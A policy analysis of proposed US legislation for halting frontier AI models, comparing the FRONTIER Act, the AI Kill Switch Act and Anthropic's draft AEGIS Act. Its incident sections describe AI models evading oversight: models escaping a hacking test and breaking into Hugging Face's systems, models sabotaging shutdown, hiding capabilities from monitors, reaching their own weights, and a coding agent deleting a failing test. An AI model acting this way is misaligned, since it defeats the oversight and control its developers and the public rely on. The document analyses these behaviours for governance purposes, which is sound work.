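The bill grew out of a much longer discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated ten days before the order against Anthropic. The 269-page draft also covered less related subjects, such as AI lessons in schools. It would have required frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo audits by licensed outside auditors. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the sponsors chose these duties over government approval before release. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

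Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. He still opposed passing it as written, mainly because it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. He singled out five provisions as important for catastrophic risk, none of which was a power to halt a model. He was also unsure what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's safeguards inadequate, since the draft penalized developers for things like failing to hire an auditor or withholding records.

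For Bullock, the June shutdown, improvised and without due process for the company, showed why Congress should legislate.

The bill, introduced seven weeks after the draft, dropped most of the draft's provisions, including $100 million a year for CAISI. It kept the reporting and auditing duties and added section 8.

### What the Secretary would have to find

The trigger for a halt is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so most of the meaning lies in the definition of a catastrophic risk. That is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least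 one of these things:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and information publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 8 applies to every developer of a frontier model, regardless of revenue.

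The definition applies "imminent" to the risk, although the word suggests a disaster that is about to happen. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model has a 2% chance of causing a long regional blackout over the next year, and that it would do so by carrying out an autonomous cyberattack that destroyed more than $1 billion of equipment. A Secretary could argue that this risk is present today, even though the blackout may be months away and will probably never happen.

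The developer would reply that every existing risk is present, so this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant. Courts do sometimes read a defined term in light of its ordinary meaning. But the Secretary must normally give a developer notice and time to fix the problem before halting a model, which makes little sense if "imminent" means within hours. The bill also leaves "material" undefined and sets no minimum probability. The Secretary's reading seems to fit the text slightly better, though a cautious government lawyer would not rely on it.

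The Secretary does not have to weigh the danger against the cost of the halt. In the worked example, avoiding a 2% chance of a $1 billion disaster is worth about $20 million, while the 30-day halt costs $200 million. Section 8 still appears to allow the halt, though a court might call the order arbitrary if the Secretary had ignored the cost altogether. The Secretary could reduce the cost with a narrower order, because the bill allows restrictions on particular users, uses or channels of access, or restrictions that apply only while a specified safeguard is missing.

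### The two stages and their deadlines

Every halt under section 8 begins with a provisional order. The Secretary can issue one on a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, without a full finding or a technical assessment. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so an afternoon of phone calls like Anthropic's might be enough. If the danger is too close to allow even that much time, the Secretary can skip the notice, but must explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

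A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it as often as necessary for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

This is the slowest timetable for a developer that contests a provisional order:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order and the halt takes effect |
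| 3 | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to Congress, if the Secretary issued it on day 0 |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide an application received on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order can end sooner if the developer applies earlier, because the order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer applies on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the order lapses by day 38, even if the developer loses. The Secretary therefore needs to have the written finding ready by then.

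The Secretary gains little by stalling. Once a developer has applied for a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order until the decision comes out, and the provisional order still lapses on day 45. The Secretary also can't simply issue a second provisional order against the same activity, because it must rest on materially different facts.

For the invented developer in the worked example, a 45-day halt would cost $300 million and a 135-day halt $900 million.

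### What "adequate evidence" might mean

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill does not define adequate evidence, but federal purchasing rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor suspected of misconduct. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that the misconduct occurred. In Horne Brothers v. Laird (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington compared that standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The same court would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act. If it kept that meaning, the Secretary could win with evidence well short of "more likely than not".

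The hearing is also internal. The Secretary decides the result and may choose the officer who conducts it. The hearing covers only the provisional order, so the developer gets no hearing on the final order's written finding or on any renewal. The bill doesn't expressly forbid a final order after the developer has won the hearing, although a court would probably find such an order arbitrary unless new evidence had appeared.

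But the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order, which Commerce did not do for Anthropic in June. The bill lets the Secretary send Congress secret material in a classified annex but contains no similar arrangement for the hearing. A Secretary whose best evidence came from spies might therefore leave it out and defend the order with weaker evidence.

A developer can also apply to have an order rescinded at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Each order must state the conditions that would end it and any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce published no such conditions for Fable 5.

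### When a court can step in

No court may review, block or pause a provisional order on its merits until there is a final order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, or withdraws it after a deal with the developer, no court ever reviews it on its merits. The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 would fall well within the time a provisional order can last.

The act expressly preserves only constitutional claims against section 8 itself or against the structure or authority of the Secretary under the act. A developer that accused the Secretary of punishing it for criticizing the President would be challenging one order rather than the law. It could still have a good argument for being heard, because courts usually expect Congress to speak clearly before they read a law as barring constitutional claims.

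After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible, but has no deadline for ruling. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A developer with a respectable scientific case could therefore still lose if the Secretary had considered the evidence and explained the decision.

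The same limit applies to a temporary pause. Under Winter, the judge considers whether the developer is likely to win, but section 8 lets the judge suspend a final order "only if" the court determines that the order is unlawful, which seems to require deciding the case first. The government can get an injunction much more easily. If it shows that someone has violated an order or is about to, the judge must issue one, even without proof of irreparable harm. In Starbucks v. McKinney, the Supreme Court found no such clear instruction from Congress.

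The long wait for a judge may be the bill's greatest constitutional weakness. The coal-mining law in Hodel required an answer to a request for temporary relief within five days. Section 8 gives the official who ordered the halt 14 days to answer a rescission request and 30 days to issue a hearing decision. The extra time needed to judge model evaluations, compared with mine walls, might justify a slower final decision, but it hardly explains the lack of early review by a judge.

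### Who would warn the Secretary

The bill requires the largest developers to hire an independent evaluator, called an independent verification organization. This applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, probably only a handful of companies. The evaluator gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and it must examine internal use as well as public releases. If it determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

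The deadline runs from when the evaluator reaches that conclusion, so a slow or timid evaluator could suspect danger for weeks without breaking the rule. Moreover, safeguards count as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator could therefore keep quiet about a dangerous model it considered useful enough, even though the Secretary would have the power to halt it.

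The evaluator's incentives are mixed. If it misses a danger, victims can sue it only for death or serious injury, and they must prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused the harm. This immunity covers losses from a disaster but does not clearly cover a claim by the developer, who is also the evaluator's client, for revenue lost to a false alarm. However, the government can revoke the licence of an evaluator that neglects its duties, which gives the evaluator a reason to report dangers.

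Smaller frontier developers have no such evaluator. They must report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary for AI security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody gets hurt. The under secretary must review each report but has no duty to pass it to the Secretary.

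The bill gives the under secretary no subpoena power. For the largest developers, the under secretary can order an extra assessment by the evaluator, which is a reasonable substitute. But for a younger company with one very capable model, the Secretary might have to prove an imminent danger largely from what the company chose to report. The bill also appropriates no money for the new office, which will make it harder to hire people who can understand a model evaluation.

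### Penalties, and copies that an order can't reach

Anyone who violates an emergency order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each further day counts as another violation. The invented developer loses about $6.7 million a day during a halt, so at the maximum penalty, defying the order would cost it more than complying. A bigger company might earn more than $10 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it. The criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison, would be a stronger deterrent for its executives.

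The order also binds affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly works with the developer on the halted activity, which would presumably include a cloud company that kept serving the model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order extends to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the halted model's outputs, so a developer cannot easily evade a halt by making small changes and renaming the model. The order does little about published weights, because it does not bind someone who has already downloaded them and acts independently of the developer.

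### A rule for the President too

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that bypassed section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately to block it.

This clause seems to be a response to the June shutdown, but might not have prevented it. Lutnick cited a risk of foreign military-intelligence use in his letter, which the government could describe as a ground other than catastrophic risk. The clause still applies whenever catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the real reason, but the developer would have to prove that from documents the government holds. The clause probably wouldn't cover the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which is a procurement matter.

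Somewhat oddly, this means an official who believes that a model could kill hundreds of people must follow section 8, with its deadlines and written reasons, while an official who claims a lesser danger can use any other law that fits. If a model is already attacking other computers, the FBI or the military might also want to shut down the servers running it. The bill does not specify how they should coordinate with Commerce or whether the clause would prevent the shutdown.

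### Whether the Secretary faces enough checks

The President can fire the Secretary of Commerce, a cabinet member, at any time. The under secretary is a weak check on the Secretary, who appoints that official and can ignore their advice. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods relevant to the finding. It does not require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by publishing none.

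The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions. Provisional orders go to four congressional committees within three days but not to the public. A halt would still be hard to keep secret, because the committees include members of both parties and section 8 doesn't bar the developer from speaking about it. But Congress would have no quick way to overrule it.

Lutnick's record illustrates two ways the power could go wrong. Bullock noted that Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, which suggests that he might ignore a real danger. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats opened an investigation in November into whether his family's Nvidia holdings had influenced his decisions about one of the company's customers. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that they did, but section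 8 itself has no rule requiring a Secretary with a financial interest to step aside.

Section 8 gives developers much more protection than the law Commerce used in June: reasons, evidence, an end date and eventual court review. The serious gap is in the first 45 days, when a Secretary with a grudge could halt a model just before an important launch, have the department's own staff uphold the order, and let it lapse before any judge saw the evidence. The rule against repeat orders would prevent a second halt on the same facts, but the launch would already be ruined.

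Congress could narrow this gap and still let the agency act at once. The halt could stay in force while a judge took a few days to check whether real evidence supported it.

### Whether the trigger is too high to use

The opposite worry is that few dangers would qualify. The single-incident rule would exclude a model that helps thousands of separate criminals steal a total of $2 billion. It would also exclude a series of smaller accidents, unless they were evidence of a material risk of a much larger one.

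The Fable 5 jailbreak would have been a doubtful case under the bill. The exploit code could count as help with a cyber weapon, but Anthropic had found that other models could write it too, and it is unclear whether that would have mattered. Help counts only if it is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic, but the exclusion for public information does not cover anything available only from other AI models, which favours the government. Commerce would also have needed a reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage from one incident, and it has published none.

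OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition better. It combined a loss of control with a cyberattack, and section 8 covers internal use. The damage was far below the threshold, but the Secretary would need to show only a material risk that the next incident would be catastrophic. Experts could easily disagree in good faith about whether such a risk existed.

In practice, how strict the trigger is depends on who applies it. During the provisional stage, the Secretary does, and could probably have halted Fable 5 for 18 days under section 8 on the same evidence. A high trigger would protect the developer mainly after a final order, and only to the extent that a deferential judge enforced it.

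A reluctant Secretary is therefore a bigger obstacle to a necessary halt than the Act's wording. The Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, even after an evaluator's referral. The twice-yearly reports to Congress must list the orders the Secretary issued but need not list the warnings the Secretary turned down. State attorneys general can sign up to receive evaluators' referrals, so someone outside the Commerce Department could at least learn that a warning had gone unanswered.

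### State law and the November revision

The FRONTIER Act would also limit state regulation. As introduced, it bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill targets. States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, and rules that protect children.

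This matters for halts because audits and incident reports are how a government learns that a model is dangerous. States that couldn't require them would depend on whatever federal reports they were allowed to see. The three areas do not include halt orders, and the clause that binds the President applies only to federal officials, so a state could try to pass its own halt law. A developer would surely argue that such a law conflicted with section 8.

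Industry, civil society and labour groups had all opposed the June draft's broader limit on state law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze in court to attack state laws, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. One signer, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was still criticizing the freeze at a panel on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bill introduced in July is narrower than the draft, but its limits on state law have no expiry date.

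At the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, argued for one consistent national standard. He said that differing state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and might lead some services to leave a state. This is an objection to differing state laws, not to emergency orders. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

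On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that would turn the ban on state obligations into a floor. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". It isn't obvious whether a law that requires faster incident reports but weaker audits would qualify. A floor would also leave companies with many of the differing state rules that Schruers wants to avoid.

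Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes is to section 8, but Trahan had not released the full text by late November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate that Democrats control.

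## The AI Kill Switch Act, under which an incident must come first

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Both bills are agency-first. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, and the company would have to obey while it appealed. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets an official act on a risk, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires something to have gone wrong already.

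### Which systems and companies it covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in the text Lieu posted, covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. It applies to a company only if the company operates the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

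The revenue test is awkward for a law about new technology because it would exclude a young company with one very capable model and few customers. Read literally, it might even exempt a large company's newest model, because a model launched in June earned nothing the year before. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would presumably count revenue from all of a company's frontier models, and a court might well agree, but a developer fighting a shutdown would certainly argue for the literal reading.

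DHS could fix some of this itself, because it must update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the posted text of the bill gives it no power to change the definition of an incident.

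Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill, as currently written, would not affect open-weight models, which he called a difficult problem. His office reposted the interview as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

### The duty to keep an off switch

DHS would have to write rules requiring each covered company to keep the technical means to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, shut it down, and suspend a single account or pattern of use. When writing the rules, DHS must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. As Anadolu Agency explains, officials would get no direct access to a developer's servers, so the company would carry out any order itself.

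Turning off a hosted model completely is easy. Anthropic did it within hours in June because it had no way to exclude only foreign users. A halt would be much less disruptive if a company could reliably block one kind of request or move its customers to an older model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt customers' businesses unless they can switch to another model. Preparing for these milder steps would help whichever law officials used, but DHS only has to consider them, so its final rules could leave them out.

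### The incidents that count

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must act through CISA and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these events counts, provided that it happens outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
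- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

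Only the third item requires any harm, and its damage figure is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Incidents under the other items could be trivial. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program has arguably pursued an unintended goal. A Secretary with a grudge could probably find a similar incident in the records of any widely used AI agent. So although the bill makes officials wait for an incident, such incidents may be very common.

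### Why an event is easier to prove, and what waiting costs

An incident leaves records, so if a model ignored a shutdown instruction, investigators can find out when an engineer sent the instruction and what the model did next. The Secretary could subpoena the logs, a power that the under secretary for AI security lacks under the FRONTIER Act. The company's experts may interpret the logs differently, but a judge can still check the agency's account against them. A judge could not check a forecast of risk this way. Requiring an incident also protects companies, since an official can exaggerate a risk more easily than invent an incident.

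The advantage is smaller for some items on the list. Deaths are easy to count, although it may be hard to prove that the model caused them. But a log does not directly record an "intention" or a "goal". If a model gives its monitoring software an incomplete account of what it did, experts could reasonably disagree about whether it concealed something or made a mistake. The bill sets no standard of proof for settling such disagreements.

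Requiring an incident first makes proof easier, but it means the government must let the first incident happen. That incident will sometimes be small and give useful warning, but it will sometimes be the disaster that the government needed to prevent.

In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a model with a 0.5% daily chance of causing a $20 billion disaster has an expected cost of about $2.8 billion over 30 days. Suppose that three in four such disasters follow a smaller incident that gives the Secretary time to act. Waiting for an incident then has an expected cost of about $700 million, compared with $200 million for halting the model at the start. But if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous at all, the expected cost of waiting falls to $70 million, and waiting is better.

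An incident trigger therefore suits models that are probably harmless, as long as most disasters come with a warning, but nobody knows whether they do. A model that ignores instructions may well misbehave in small ways first, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon might give no sign until people fall ill.

Supporters have sometimes described a broader power than the bill grants. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the part about the off switch that companies must maintain. DHS could require a company to be able to slow its model when there is evidence of a credible risk, but it could issue an emergency order only after an incident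 had occurred.

### What the Secretary could order, and how a company could contest it

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This rule is important because the trigger is so easy to meet. It should stop a Secretary from shutting down a whole model over one deleted test, and it gives a company specific grounds to object if blocking a single capability would have been enough. But the order must be proportionate to the incident rather than to the danger it reveals. Suppose a model gains access to its own weights and does nothing with them. It has caused no harm yet, but the incident may still justify a shutdown. The word "nature" is probably broad enough to allow one, though the company would dispute that.

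The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The records are important for any later appeal because they are the best evidence of what happened. DHS must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises, and report to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for that report and does not require DHS to publish it.

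The bill doesn't require notice or a hearing before an order, and it sets no expiry date for orders. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the halt stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer. The coal-mining law in Hodel set the same five-day limit, but under the Kill Switch Act silence counts as a refusal, so the Secretary could reject the request without giving a reason. By the end of that week, the invented developer would have lost about $47 million.

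The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for a ruling. It also sets no standard of review, so the judges would probably apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to the agency's record. But the company doesn't have to wait for a final order, and the bill doesn't forbid the court from pausing the halt. A company could therefore ask for a pause on the first day, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would normally have to wait up to 45 days. This protection partly makes up for the missing expiry date.

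Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum and about three times what the hypothetical developer would lose by obeying. Other violations, such as failing to maintain an off switch, carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. The Secretary can impose either penalty only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider whether it acted in good faith. The Act includes no criminal penalties.

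An exception for technical defects could weaken these provisions. A defect that leads to a violation doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report, but if an off switch failed during an emergency, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair it without a fine.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the bill

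On 16 July 2026, a week before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and there was no evidence that public models had been tampered with. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack, and had made them less likely than usual to refuse such tasks. The models escaped the test environment and reached the internet.

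Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by this breach and by the June dispute over Anthropic's models, but neither event fits the bill's text well. The June order came after researchers found a jailbreak. There were no reported deaths or large losses, and no sign that the model had resisted its developer's control.

The breach looks like a better fit, but the bill excludes incidents inside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a test. DHS could argue that the test ended when the models left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit and that its evaluation was still running. DHS's reading seems more sensible, but an emergency power shouldn't depend on winning that argument.

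A separate difficulty is that the bill may not cover the unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. The text is slightly more favourable to DHS, because that requirement is part of the definition of a covered company, while a covered system needs only to have used enough computing power. DHS could argue that OpenAI is covered because of the models it sells, and that the bill then applies to its internal models as well. That argument would not work against a company that kept all its models to itself.

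Even then, DHS would have to find a covered incident. Breaking into another company's computers is not on the list, and there is no public sign of $100 million in damage. The obvious category is loss of control, but the year's best-known loss of control fits it surprisingly badly. The category requires an unintended goal, and according to Anadolu Agency, the models were pursuing the narrow objective of the test. OpenAI could say that it intended the goal but not the method. The bill's examples include altering safety restrictions without permission, but the models apparently got around the test's restrictions rather than altering them. DHS would have to argue that breaking into another company was itself an unintended goal.

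The reporting deadline would not have helped either. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 21 July, it could have waited until 5 August to tell DHS.

The dates explain part of the mismatch. Anadolu Agency calls OpenAI's disclosure the immediate catalyst for the bill, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced anything. The sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill, but had apparently drafted its terms without considering the breach.

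### The sponsors' answer

Neither sponsor appears to have explained the testing exclusion publicly. Lieu came closest in his August interview, when he said, "We don't slow down how they build their models," and added that being able to shut a model down matters after the company has completed it and discovered a serious flaw. This suggests he left development alone deliberately. Yet in the same interview he said unauthorized hacks by AI models made the bill urgent, and the recent hacks by Anthropic's and Meta's models had also happened during cybersecurity testing.

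Some exclusion for test behaviour is justified, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and often succeed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, notes that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight. If every such result counted as an incident, DHS could halt almost any frontier model, and developers would have a strong reason to test less. This reasoning applies only to behaviour that stays inside the test, so Congress could keep the exclusion for that behaviour and drop it once a model reaches anyone else's computers.

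### Where the bill stands

The bill had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, ten Democrats and two Republicans, according to PRIA's legislative tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee's Republicans have promoted other ideas, including a board that would investigate major cyber incidents but have no enforcement power, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Such a board could help establish whether an incident had occurred, but it would need a majority vote to open an investigation.

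Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, so he will have more influence over the agenda if he has to reintroduce the bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

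## Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, under which a federal judge must approve a halt

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington for a halt, and the model would keep running until the judge agreed. Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, a cabinet secretary can halt a model first and defend the decision afterwards.

The draft is dated 29 September 2026, about three months after the June shutdown ended. Politico reported it on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*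 links to a copy of the text and collects other critics' reactions.

### From an evaluator's warning to a judge's order

The trigger for a halt is a foreseeable, imminent risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The draft calls this an "enumerated risk" because the danger must come from a listed source. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* identifies the sources as a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls.

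Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each large developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent enumerated risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Because the 72 hours start only when the assessment is complete, an evaluator that noticed something alarming in the first week of a two-month review might not tell Commerce until the review was over.

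The Secretary of Commerce would then have to approve in writing a request to the federal district court in Washington. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, read the leaked text and said the request must include the Secretary's detailed explanation of why no alternative to a halt would prevent the catastrophe. The judge owes that explanation no deference and must consider how restricting the model would harm the developer and others. If the judge agrees, the order can stop a model's development, release or use inside the company.

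Cimino described the court request as "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". If the law required that backing, Commerce would have no case if the evaluator missed a danger. Even if it didn't, the evaluator's report would probably be the government's best evidence, so the quality of evaluators matters more here than in a design in which the agency acts first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information and its requirement that developers employ evaluators continuously. But he objected that evaluators need no government licence, and he expects unlicensed evaluators to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can revoke a careless evaluator's licence.

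### What the judge would have to believe

Published accounts of the draft mention no standard of proof, such as "more likely than not" or "clear and convincing evidence". They also mention no deadline for the judge and no limit on how long a halt may last. If the statute did not set a standard, the judge would probably apply Winter and ask whether irreparable harm was likely.

Much would depend on the word "imminent". The FRONTIER Act's definition arguably covers a 2% chance of a long blackout at some point in the next year. If a judge gave "imminent" its everyday meaning, Commerce would have to show that the blackout might happen within days or weeks. Few evaluators could say that about any model, because they can't tell from testing a model's abilities when somebody will use it to do harm.

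Cimino said Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can for urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz points out that under the workplace law a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. Federal court rules allow the same in civil cases generally, if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. Commerce could therefore probably seek a restraining order under the AEGIS Act even if the draft doesn't mention one, unless the draft's own procedure rules it out.

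A fast judge would remove most of the cost of waiting. The invented model in the worked example has a one-in-ten chance of carrying a 0.5% daily risk of a $20 billion disaster. Leaving it on for two days has an expected cost of about $20 million, while halting it would cost about $13 million. A two-day wait would therefore leave society about $7 million worse off on average, a modest price for an independent check. Over 30 days, the expected cost of leaving it on rises to about $280 million, compared with $200 million for the halt.

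But speed doesn't help if the agency loses. In this example the model is probably harmless, and even if it is dangerous, a disaster on any given day is unlikely. A judge who required catastrophe to be likely and imminent would refuse the order, perhaps within hours, and the model would stay on. The demanding trigger is a bigger obstacle for Commerce than the need for a judge's approval.

### What Anthropic kept and dropped from its June proposal

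Anthropic says the draft puts its earlier policy proposals into legislative language. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, left the choice between court-first and agency-first approaches to lawmakers. It listed remedies an agency might use: fines, a ban on releasing further models until a developer corrects a violation, and in extreme cases restrictions on models already in use. It also listed ways to prevent abuse of these powers, including one that would let the agency obtain remedies only by filing a lawsuit.

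For imminent catastrophic risks, the framework suggested either fast-tracking the lawsuit or permitting provisional remedies, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. The second option would let the government act at once but leave the final decision to a judge. It would also close the most serious gap in the FRONTIER Act, the 45 days in which no court can examine the evidence. The September draft keeps the lawsuit, but no published account of it mentions provisional remedies.

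The draft also has a narrower trigger than the framework. Under the framework, an agency could act when a developer had not published a required report, or when its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access to do the job. These facts are easy to prove because a judge needs no theory of AI risk to decide them. The agency could also act if an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even if the harm was not imminent. Under the draft, the government could block a model only for an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft. A developer that obstructed its evaluator might be fined, but it could keep its model running.

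The draft's list of dangers omits automated AI research, which the framework included alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework also discussed licensing evaluators, rating them, and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. Cimino said Anthropic was still working on that problem.

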